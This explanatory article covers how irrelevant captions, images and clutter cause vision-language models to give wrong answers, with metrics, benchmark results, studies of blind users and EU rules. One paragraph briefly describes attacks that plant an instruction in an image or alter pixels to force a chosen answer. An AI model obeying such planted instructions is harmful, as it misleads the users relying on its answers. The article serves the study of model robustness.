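# How irrelevant content in real-world inputs makes vision-language models fail

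## What counts as a distraction?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or, in some products, actions such as mouse clicks. People give it photographs, charts, scanned forms or screenshots with a question, and it writes an answer. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, whose weights anyone can download.

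Most VLM benchmarks pair an uncluttered image with a question about it. Real-world inputs usually include other material, such as the marketing copy around a product photo, the advertisements on a web page, or the scans from earlier visits in a patient's file. This material is often irrelevant to the question, in which case researchers call it a distractor. Adding distractors makes VLMs get some questions wrong that they answered correctly without them.

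### Origins in text-only models

Later studies followed the design of an experiment that used only text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

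"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tests models on 100 math word problems with irrelevant sentences added. The added sentences came from templates and varied in whether the topic matched the problem, whether the person named was connected to one of its characters, and whether the number was similar in size to the numbers already there. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, of which 4,000 were tested. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its steps, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every added sentence tested, but this is a strict measure, since each problem had about 40 variants and a single error counted as failure.

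Irrelevant sentences did the most harm when they were on the problem's topic, with accuracy at 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic sentences. Telling the model in the prompt that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%.

Shi and colleagues cite earlier psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the problem-solving accuracy of children and some adults, and 2017 work by Jia and Liang on misleading sentences in reading-comprehension tests. The model Shi and colleagues tested is years out of date, but later models had the same weakness, at least for a while. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from symbolic graphs so they could control exactly how much irrelevant material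 they included. They found that this material still impaired both the choice of solution steps and the arithmetic.

### From pixels to an answer

A VLM faces the same difficulty with more kinds of input. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, appears throughout the research on distraction and serves as the example here. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A small network called the merger combines the vectors of every four neighbouring patches into one vector of the length that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors.

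Each vector that enters the language model is a token, which represents a piece of text or part of an image. A square image 896 pixels wide is divided into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, which become 1,024 tokens at four patches per token. The newer Qwen3-VL uses 784 tokens for the same image because its patches are larger, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Current closed models use a similar scheme. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches, so a 1,024 × 1,024 image needs 1,024 patches. A 1,000 × 1,000 image takes 1,296 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide.

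Image tokens and text tokens form a single sequence. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open VLMs with different encoders and different ways of dividing an image, and all seven combine the tokens this way. Nothing in the sequence marks which tokens are relevant unless the user's wording does. If a user sends Qwen2.5-VL six 896×896-pixel photographs and only one is relevant to the question, the sequence contains 5,120 irrelevant image tokens.

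The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each layer an operation called attention updates every token's representation with information from other tokens. Attention is the only channel between positions, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain. For the token at position *i*, the layer computes a weight for each position *j*:

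$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

The query vector *q* and key vector *k* are computed from the two tokens' current representations, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights set how much each token's content contributes to token *i*. The mask *M* is 0 for positions up to *i* and minus infinity for later ones, so later positions get a weight of zero.

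A softmax turns finite scores into positive fractions that sum to one, so every earlier token gets some weight, though a useless caption may get very little. The mask also prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. In the LLaVA family of open models, which Zhang and colleagues studied, the image comes before the question, so image tokens inside the language model cannot draw on the question. The model can only separate relevant from irrelevant image content later, when the question's tokens and the tokens after them draw on the image.

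The answer comes from the last position in the input, often called the readout token. The model converts that position's final representation into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

Researchers use attention knockout to find out which connections matter. They set chosen entries of the mask to minus infinity, which cuts the link between those tokens, and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues did this on four LLaVA models with questions about everyday photographs. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image moved into the question's tokens. In the middle layers, information about the specific objects in the question followed. The higher layers carried the combined result to the readout token. The study used one image per question and only questions that the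 models got right, so its results describe how useful visual information travels. They also suggest a route that useless information could take. Other designs may differ in detail. Qwen3-VL has the same three parts, but according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also injects visual features from several layers of the encoder into matching layers of the language model.

### A hat shop, a question and a caption

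One of the test items that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand shows a shop full of straw hats. The model must name the colour that only one hat has, choosing from red, blue, beige and black. The photograph shows that the answer is red. An accompanying caption describes the shelves, the mannequin heads and the piles of hats, and lists white, blue, green, beige and black among the colours on sale. Several of the seven open models answer correctly from the photograph alone but wrongly when the caption is added.

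The caption is a distractor because it meets two conditions. It is irrelevant to the question, meaning that someone who had only the caption could not work out the answer, and it doesn't change the correct answer, since the hat is red with or without it. A caption can be irrelevant in this sense and still be on-topic. This one is about hats and even their colours, which is probably why it does harm, much as the on-topic sentences did in the arithmetic problems.

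If the photograph had no caption but was so blurred that the red hat was hard to tell from its neighbours, the problem would be image corruption. Image corruption is damage to the picture itself, such as noise, blur, compression or simulated fog, that adds no new meaning. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also distinguish it from distraction in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* A distractor leaves the evidence in plain view but competes with it.

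Next, suppose the photograph is sharp, but the caption contradicts it by giving blue as the colour that only one hat has. If the user wanted the answer to come from the image, a model that answers "blue" is wrong because it followed the caption, which is a different error from being distracted. Tests built on such conflicts measure which source a model follows. In the hat-shop item as Zhou and colleagues wrote it, the caption does not contradict the photograph on anything that was asked.

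Finally, somebody might plant the content on purpose. They could paste an instruction to answer "black" into the picture, or change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Unlike ordinary distractors, these attacks come from an adversary who can try again after each failure and keep whatever works. A test with naturally occurring distractors estimates how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, so a model that does well on the test could still be vulnerable to attack.

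### Where the borders blur

Whether content is irrelevant depends on the question. The hat-shop caption also lists the colours of the hatbands, so it becomes evidence when the user asks about those colours. No filter can therefore remove irrelevant captions in advance unless the user's question is known.

Content can also help without containing the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that for Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, the most likely continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came first, they became "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence isn't about Argentina, but it indicates what kind of answer fits. It meets both conditions for a distractor, even though it improved the result.

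A third difficulty is whether false content can count as a distraction. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues insert the claim that the Earth is flat before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. The claim is false but has no bearing on the object, so it counts as a distractor under the definition used here. Sun and colleagues would exclude it because they require added content to be factually correct. Liu and colleagues also count contradictory information as a distraction, so their results mix distraction with conflict.

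Attacks and distractions also overlap. An attacker can use material that is true but irrelevant, and an annotator wrote the hat-shop caption to steer models towards a wrong option. A label stuck over part of a photograph can be both a distractor and a corruption, because it can add meaning while hiding evidence.

Because the line between relevant and distracting content is unclear, checking test items deserves as much attention as the scores. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reject any extra image that could answer the question by itself. If the question is where the wineglass stands, a second photograph with another wineglass would add a second legitimate answer.

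For their main set, Zhou and colleagues instead had a strong commercial model (Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6) answer each candidate question from the image alone, from the caption alone, and from both. They kept a question about the image only if the model was right with the image, right with both, and wrong with the caption alone. This rule and its counterpart for questions about the text removed 74.5% of the candidates. Because a question is dropped if its caption misleads the checking model even when it also sees the image, the set probably underrepresents the distractors that trouble strong models most.

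Whether a caption is irrelevant is partly a matter of judgement, so checking can be uncertain. In a second set, Zhou and colleagues added captions by automatic retrieval, which selects text on a similar topic. A judge model found that 9.6% of these captions either leaked the right answer or asserted a wrong one. Two people then checked 50 of the discarded items. Excluding items with ambiguous options, one confirmed a fault in 50% of cases and the other in 67%. Leaks were almost absent among the items the judge kept. The judge therefore erred towards discarding harmless captions, which is better than keeping faulty ones.

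### Measuring the loss

Take a set of questions and put each to the model twice, once on clean input (without the distractor) and once on distracted input. Three measures follow directly:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{distracted accuracy}$$

$$\text{relative robustness} = \frac{\text{distracted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions right on clean input and wrong on distracted input}}{\text{questions right on clean input}}$$

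The accuracy drop is in percentage points. Relative robustness also applies to image corruption, with accuracy on the corrupted images as the numerator. Shi and colleagues call the same ratio normalised accuracy. For their main result, it is 72.4 divided by 95.0, or 76.2%.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on clean input. A distractor turns 6 of those right answers wrong, and 4 of the 10 wrong answers right.

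| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean input | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Wrong on clean input | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Relative robustness is 88/90, or 97.8%, and the flip rate is 6/90, or 6.7%. The accuracy drop is small because the four repaired answers offset four of the six broken ones, but those repairs don't help a user who received a broken answer.

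Real results show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. On 2,067 questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 941 correctly from the image alone. Zhou and colleagues report that adding irrelevant captions made 128 of those answers wrong and corrected 107 that had been wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but the flip rate was 13.6%. Relative robustness was 97.8%, the same as in the invented example, with twice the flip rate. On the same questions, InternVL3-8B lost slightly more accuracy, 1.2 points, but its flip rate was only 3.4%. The older LLaVA model therefore looks marginally safer when the two are ranked by accuracy drop, even though its flip rate is four times as high.

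A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25% with or without distractors. Its accuracy drop is therefore zero and its relative robustness is 100%, even though three quarters of its correct answers become wrong when distractors are added.

The flip rate has weaknesses too. It counts only questions that the model first got right, so each model faces a different set, and it treats lucky guesses as right answers. If each model either knew an answer or picked at random among the four options, about 40% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 941 correct answers were lucky guesses, compared with roughly 5% of InternVL3-8B's. This assumption is crude, but some of the gap between the two flip rates surely comes from guesses that almost any change to the input would overturn. Zhou and colleagues tested for such instability by replacing each caption with meaningless filler of the same length.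 Across the seven models, filler flipped 3.6% of right answers on average, while the true captions flipped 7.8%. A control like this makes a flip rate easier to interpret.

They also use a simpler measure, grounding strength, which is a model's accuracy when it receives only the input that contains the answer, whether image or text. LLaVA-1.5-7B's grounding strength on the questions above is 46%.

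Circular accuracy deals with guessing more directly. The tester asks each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options, so that the correct answer stands in each position once, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Huynh and colleagues score each rotation 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiply the scores that belong to one question, and average these products over all questions. The result is a simple share:

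$$\text{circular accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions right in every rotation}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A question's product is 0 if the model gets even one rotation wrong. A model that always chooses the first option scores 25% on ordinary four-option questions but has a circular accuracy of 0%. A model that guesses independently at random on each rotation has a circular accuracy of about 0.4%. This strictness also makes small disturbances look large. If a distractor makes a model fail one of the four rotations of every question, average accuracy across rotations falls from 100% to 75%, while circular accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Huynh and colleagues report both measures, and a loss in one is not directly comparable to a loss in the other.

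## Why is resistance to distraction a reliability requirement?

The argument that a VLM must resist distractors before anyone can call it reliable runs as follows:

1. Researchers and developers mostly measure accuracy on curated inputs, where somebody matched each question to an image that answers it.
2. Deployed systems receive whatever their users happen to send.
3. Distractors turn some right answers into wrong ones, and they break more answers than they repair.

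If all three statements hold, accuracy on the benchmark overstates accuracy in use. This conclusion covers only the part of the gap that distractors cause. Real questions can be much easier than benchmark questions (blind users often ask "What color is this shirt?"), so a product could be more accurate in use than on a hard benchmark and still get some answers wrong because of clutter.

Liu and colleagues say that widely used benchmarks such as ScienceQA, TextVQA and MathVista have curated inputs that look little like real deployment data. They add that distraction-free inputs are rare in practice, but give no figure.

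Researchers curate their data even when they start from authentic material. Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022), in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, began with 32,842 photographs that blind people had taken, each with the photographer's own question. To get questions whose answer lies in one region of the photograph, they dropped those that nobody could answer, that had several parts, that could refer to more than one region, or on which most annotators didn't agree. That left 9,998, about 30%. The filter made sense for their purpose, but it tends to remove photographs with several candidate objects. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects product captions, describes how researchers often set aside poor-quality photographs in a similar way, by labelling them "other", excluding them or leaving them to future work.

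### What real inputs contain

The second statement is harder to quantify. Blind people's photographs are among the best-documented real inputs, and many come from VizWiz, a phone app whose users send a photo, often with a question, to sighted helpers. Researchers have labelled these photos carefully, but mainly for quality flaws. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) covers 39,181 of them, with labels for blur, too much or too little light, obstruction, bad framing and rotation, but none for clutter.

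Other counts come closer to measuring how often photos contain unrelated content. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) reports that 63% of its photos contain text. The text is often what the user wants to know about, since "What does this say" is one of the five most common questions in Chen and colleagues' data. So 63% is an upper limit on the share with unrelated text, and the true share could be far lower. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that roughly 12% of such photos contain private information, which photographers can capture in the background without knowing it. Some of that information, such as the name on a letter, may also be what the user asked about.

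Chen and colleagues measured this more directly by computing what fraction of the image is filled by the region their annotators traced around each answer. The fractions vary more than in any of the five datasets they used for comparison, and many are considerably larger. They attribute this to people zooming in when they need an answer. One blind user, for example, held the camera close to the keyboard they were asking about.

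This finding complicates any simple contrast between clean benchmarks and messy real-world inputs, because some benchmark photographs from the web have more irrelevant surroundings than real users' photographs do. The dataset also contains very small answer regions, which 2022 models regularly struggled with. A small region has more surroundings but also fewer pixels of evidence, so distraction may not be the only cause of those failures.

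*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked 626 follow-up questions about their photos. The app's initial descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but its answers to follow-up questions were wrong 22.2% of the time, rising to 34.6% for questions about text or graphics. It declined to answer another 10.8% of follow-up questions. The app got addresses and cooking times wrong, and confused medication doses such as 100 mg and 200 mg. These errors were hard to notice, and participants still rated the app's interpretations as trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5.

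The 22.2% does not measure the harm from clutter, because a model can also misread a clean photograph. One plausible reason for the contrast between descriptions and answers is that a description can mention everything in view, whereas a follow-up question about a dose requires the model to select one line of one label, and distractors interfere with that kind of selection.

Blind users also have fewer ways to compensate. A sighted person can crop out the neighbouring packet or notice that the answer came from the wrong label. The same group's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), found that 92% of 316 photos were clear but only 52% showed the subject fully and without obstruction. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of the app Be My AI, reports that users often have to explicitly guide the app to the relevant details. Blind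 users may have to do this without knowing what else is in the picture.

None of these figures measures the share of inputs that contain a distractor. Collections of ordinary conversations could help estimate it. *VisionArena* (2024) contains 230,000 conversations in 135 languages between users and 38 VLMs, all from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. Someone would have to sample these conversations and judge which parts of each image and message are needed to answer the question. The rate would still come from people who were there partly to test models and may have chosen their images for that purpose.

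Screenshots and multi-page files almost always contain irrelevant content. A screenshot of a web shop includes menus, recommendations and a cookie notice whether or not the user cares about them. If someone uploads a 40-page lease and asks for the renewal date, perhaps two pages matter, but the other 38 also enter the model's input unless an earlier step removes them. A useful count of irrelevant content would have to establish how often it resembles the answer closely enough to mislead the model, as a second date in the lease might.

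### From flipped answers to failed tasks

How much a given flip rate matters depends on how often distractors turn up. Let *c* be clean accuracy, *f* the flip rate, *r* the share of wrong answers that distractors repair, and *p* the share of inputs that contain distractors. If cluttered inputs are otherwise no harder than clean ones, the error rate in use is

$$E = (1-c) + p\,[\,f c - r(1-c)\,]$$

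If a model has 95% clean accuracy and a 5% flip rate, and 30% of its inputs contain distractors that never correct a wrong answer, its error rate rises from 5% to 5% + 0.3 × 4.75%, or about 6.4%. Over 10,000 questions, that is roughly 640 errors, when a buyer relying on the benchmark would expect 500. If the distractors instead corrected a fifth of the wrong answers on those inputs, the error rate would be 6.1%.

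These inputs are assumptions, and the 30% in particular is not based on any measurement. The table shows how the error rate changes with other values, again assuming 95% clean accuracy and no repairs.

| Flip rate | Distractors in 10% of inputs | Distractors in 30% of inputs | Distractors in all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

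A phone app whose users mostly zoom in may belong in the first column. An agent that works from screenshots belongs in the last column if ordinary menus and advertisements are enough to produce the assumed flip rate.

Agents have a second problem, which is that they act in steps and one ruined step can ruin the task. If distraction ruins a share *q* of steps, independently of one another, the share of *n*-step tasks that fail because of it is

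$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 1% and 20 steps, this comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 50 steps it is 39%. Keeping the loss below 1% of 20-step tasks would require that distraction ruin no more than about one step in 2,000.

The 18% figure assumes that steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If the same banner stays on the screen throughout, a model that ignores it at the first step will probably ignore it at the tenth. With a 1% step rate, the share of tasks that fail could be as low as 1%, if all the ruined steps fall in the same tasks, or as high as 20%, if no task has more than one. The 18% is therefore close to the worst case. An agent may also notice its mistake and go back, which takes extra time but saves the task. But an agent that clicks the wrong link may land on a page with even more irrelevant material, which would raise the failure rate for the steps that follow.

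### But the average drop is small

Irrelevant content costs strong models little accuracy on average. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant images or text to science questions, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, lost 0.5 to 2.1 points. A developer could fairly ask why such a small loss deserves a separate requirement.

An average drop is the difference between broken and repaired answers, so it limits the flip rate only loosely:

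$$\frac{\text{accuracy drop}}{\text{clean accuracy}} \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \frac{100\% - \text{distracted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The flip rate is the share of correct answers that distractors turn wrong. It is lowest if distractors corrected no wrong answers, and highest if they corrected all of them, so that every remaining error is new. When Liu and colleagues added an irrelevant text hint, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.5%, which puts its flip rate between 2.2% and 14.0%. On another benchmark, RealWorldQA, its accuracy fell from 61.3% to about 58%, which gives limits of about 5% and 69%. The 69% is implausible because distractors would have to fix every one of the model's mistakes, but average accuracy alone is not enough to determine where in that range the true rate lies.

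The range of possible flip rates shrinks as clean accuracy rises. For a model that scores 98% on clean inputs and 97.5% on distracted ones, the flip rate is between 0.5% and 2.6%. The objection is largely right in this case. Distraction is a minor worry if such a model answers single questions, the answers matter little, and the test's distractors resemble those in real use.

A small loss per step can still become a large loss per task, as the 20-step example shows. Test scores may also overstate how well some models resist distraction, because a model that learned the answers in training has less need to consult the input. Liu and colleagues warn that the training data of InternVL2, an open model family, included ScienceQA, the benchmark they built their test from. The larger InternVL2 models barely lose accuracy on that test.

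The best reply to the objection is that flips remain even when a developer limits a product to the kinds of question the model passes on clean tests. This limit removes many of the ordinary errors, but flips by definition happen on questions that the model passes. If a developer could restrict the 95% model above to questions it answers correctly when clean, the developer would expect no errors, but distractors in 30% of inputs would still make the model wrong 1.5% of the time. Only a test with distractors would reveal those errors before users encountered them.

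Direct counts of flips would be better than limits, but they need checking. Liu and colleagues report one for VL-Rethinker, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, that is inconsistent with the model's accuracy. Adding irrelevant hints lowers accuracy from 88.05% to 82.30%, so at least 5.75% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, but the paper reports 2.87%. It also reports that 89.67% of questions were answered correctly both times, which is impossible on the same questions because it is higher than either accuracy. The count may come from a different subset. Either way, it can't show how many answers went from right to wrong when accuracy fell by 5.75 points.

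### What official texts require

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition of reliability: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The chapter doesn't mention irrelevant content, but its advice on accuracy applies to it. That advice is to always pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". If users of a label-reading app will photograph crowded kitchen counters, the test set should include such photos, not just single packets on white backgrounds. Handling ordinary clutter is therefore part of basic accuracy, while robustness, as the chapter defines it, also covers uses that nobody anticipated.

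The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its robustness rule applies only to high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Read narrowly, this wording doesn't cover a truthful caption about straw hats, which is hardly an error or a fault and need not be inconsistent with anything. A longer list in the Act's preamble, in *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "unexpected situations", but recitals are not strictly binding, and clutter is not very unexpected.

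A broader reading seems more likely to prevail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the rule covers unintentional causes of failure and matches what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, meaning stable performance when data are noisy or differ from the training data. Cluttered user photographs fit that description if the developer trained the model on tidy ones. Text that an attacker plants in an image would come under the Act's separate cybersecurity rule.

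Even on this reading, the Act doesn't require a flip rate of zero. Nolte and colleagues point out that the required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act accepts some residual risk. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 lets them choose the metric and doesn't specify whether the test inputs should contain distractors. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others. The duty applies to the whole system, so a provider could presumably meet part of it by adding a component that removes irrelevant material before it reaches the model.

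AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives more specific guidance in a non-binding robustness guide. The guide treats "relevance" as a desirable property, which means checking that a system's accuracy rests on the correct factors. In one worked example, a system that detects false complaints must not classify a genuine complaint as false because of a stray keyword. AESIA proposes changing 5% of the words in each complaint at random and checking whether the classification stays the same. This is close to a distraction test, but changing words can also remove relevant evidence. For agents, the guide adds "reachability", which is whether a system that acts step by step reaches its goal and avoids failure states.

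An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to make "as resilient as possible" testable are also delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, reports two missed deadlines and one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still in development.

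Whether the rule will cover a VLM product depends on how the product is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. A VLM that marks scanned exam papers would probably count as high-risk, and its provider would have to consider crossed-out working and drawings in the margin. An app that reads medicine labels to blind people resembles none of these examples and may well fall outside Article 15, although a misread dose could do more harm than an incorrect exam mark.

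## Is irrelevant content a different problem from poor image quality?

Engineers usually test a vision system's robustness by corrupting its images and counting the wrong answers. If models that cope with damaged images also coped with clutter, nobody would need separate tests with distractors.

### What damaged images cost

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered images in 49 ways. They applied 42 of these at three strengths each and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at only one, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly depend on what is visible, and 532 harder, more academic questions from MMMU-Pro. The main results come from nine models that answered with a single letter.

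At the weakest strength, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. At full strength, 38 of the 378 lowered it by more than ten. Strong upsampling, which enlarges the picture and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, was the worst setting for all nine models and lowered their scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Elastic transformation, which warps the picture locally, came second.

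The table shows average accuracy drops on MMBench for the three Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Heavy JPEG compression is ugly but does little harm. Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate was 1.6% under strong compression, compared with 36.3% under strong upsampling. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that VLMs tolerate many common corruptions because their training data is full of them. Saxena and colleagues suspect that warping and interpolation disrupt the content of the encoder's image patches, whereas darkness or compression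 leaves the arrangement of those patches intact. Both explanations are guesses. Oddly, glass blur did the most harm at its weakest setting, so the cause could lie partly in how the alteration works.

Some of the large drops are not really failures to cope with damage, because the alteration can change the right answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points and inverting their colours by 10.1, but a question about the colour of a car has a different right answer once the colours are inverted. A mirror flip likewise changes the answers to questions about left and right. A few of the 49 alterations add a line of text, a watermark or a border. These are closer to distractors than to corruption, and a medium-strength watermark lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMMU-Pro by 4.0 points.

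Losses were generally smaller on MMMU-Pro because models can answer many of its questions without the image. Having the image raised accuracy by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a newer and much larger system by connecting a vision encoder to GLM-5.3, a language model that cannot process images by itself. Moderate changes to noise, brightness or saturation caused no clear loss on MMMU-Pro. Extreme noise lowered accuracy by 21.4 points, about as much as having the image had raised it.

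### A benchmark of added distractors

Sun and colleagues built Distract-Bench to compare corruption with distraction. They collected 800 questions with images from two mathematics benchmarks, MathVision and MathVista, and from MMMU, which covers a wider range of subjects. Human annotators then added distractors to 100 of the images. Each distractor had to be meaningful and true and leave the right answer unchanged, but it could suggest a particular wrong answer. The annotators recorded how each one might mislead a model.

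These 100 examples served as patterns for the rest. For each remaining question, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked up three similar examples and wrote an editing instruction. An image model, GPT-Image2, then drew the distractor into the picture. People checked every result against the same criteria and kept 506 items, which include geometry problems, charts, tables, everyday scenes and medical images.

One item shows three waves, A, B and C, and asks which has the highest amplitude. The answer is A, the tallest. The edit adds a note that wave C has the highest frequency, which is true but irrelevant to amplitude. Four of the eight open models tested chose C.

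Six of those eight are reasoning models. Developers made five of them by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further to write out its steps, and the sixth is the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. Sun and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as the base models. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has also since replaced.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
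|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

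Distractors lowered every reasoning model's accuracy more than its base model's. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL variants were more accurate than the base model on clean inputs, but two of those three were less accurate than it once distractors were added. Losses also occur outside this benchmark. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that visual distractors lower accuracy without making the models reason for longer.

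### Do reasoning models inherit their robustness?

Sun and colleagues argue that irrelevant content and poor image quality are distinct problems because reasoning models behave like their base models under corruption but not under distraction. To test the similarity under corruption, they applied 20 kinds of corruption to 14,956 questions from eight benchmarks. For each reasoning model and its base model, they took the questions that both answered correctly on clean images and checked whether both were still right, or both wrong, on the corrupted ones. This was true of 91.1% of questions on average, ranging from 86.4% for R1-OneVision to 96.9% for MM-Eureka. Both models in each pair also had difficulty with the same benchmarks. Accuracy fell most on charts, from 81.8% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by similar amounts for the reasoning variants.

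They attribute this to a reasoning model inheriting its resistance to image damage from the base model. This is plausible, since training a model to write out steps needn't change how well it processes images. A small robot-control experiment in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) is consistent with this. Image noise lowered a robot model's success rate by 0.3 points with reasoning on and 1.5 points with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

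However, Saxena and colleagues' results fit less well. On MMMU-Pro, the worst alteration lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy by 23.1 points and the Instruct version's by only about 9. The average losses over all 133 settings were 3.8 points and roughly 0.5. The comparison is uneven because the Instruct model was answering with a single letter and scored just 35.2% on clean images, against 50.0% for the Thinking model. When Saxena and colleagues asked the Instruct model to write out its steps too, its clean accuracy rose to 42.0% and its average loss to 3.1 points. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from writing out steps, not from the extra training, and a model that uses the image more can lose more accuracy when the image is poor.

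### The same 506 questions

The 91.1% comes from a much larger and more varied pool of questions than Distract-Bench, so it can't be compared directly with a figure for distraction. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the corruption test on the original images of the 506 questions. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

| Measure | Corruption | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both models keep, or both lose, the answer | 84.5% | 82.3% |
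| Overlap between the two models' new errors | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Extra share of right answers lost by the reasoning model | −0.3 points | +5.9 points |
| Base model's lead in relative robustness | −1.3 points | +5.0 points |

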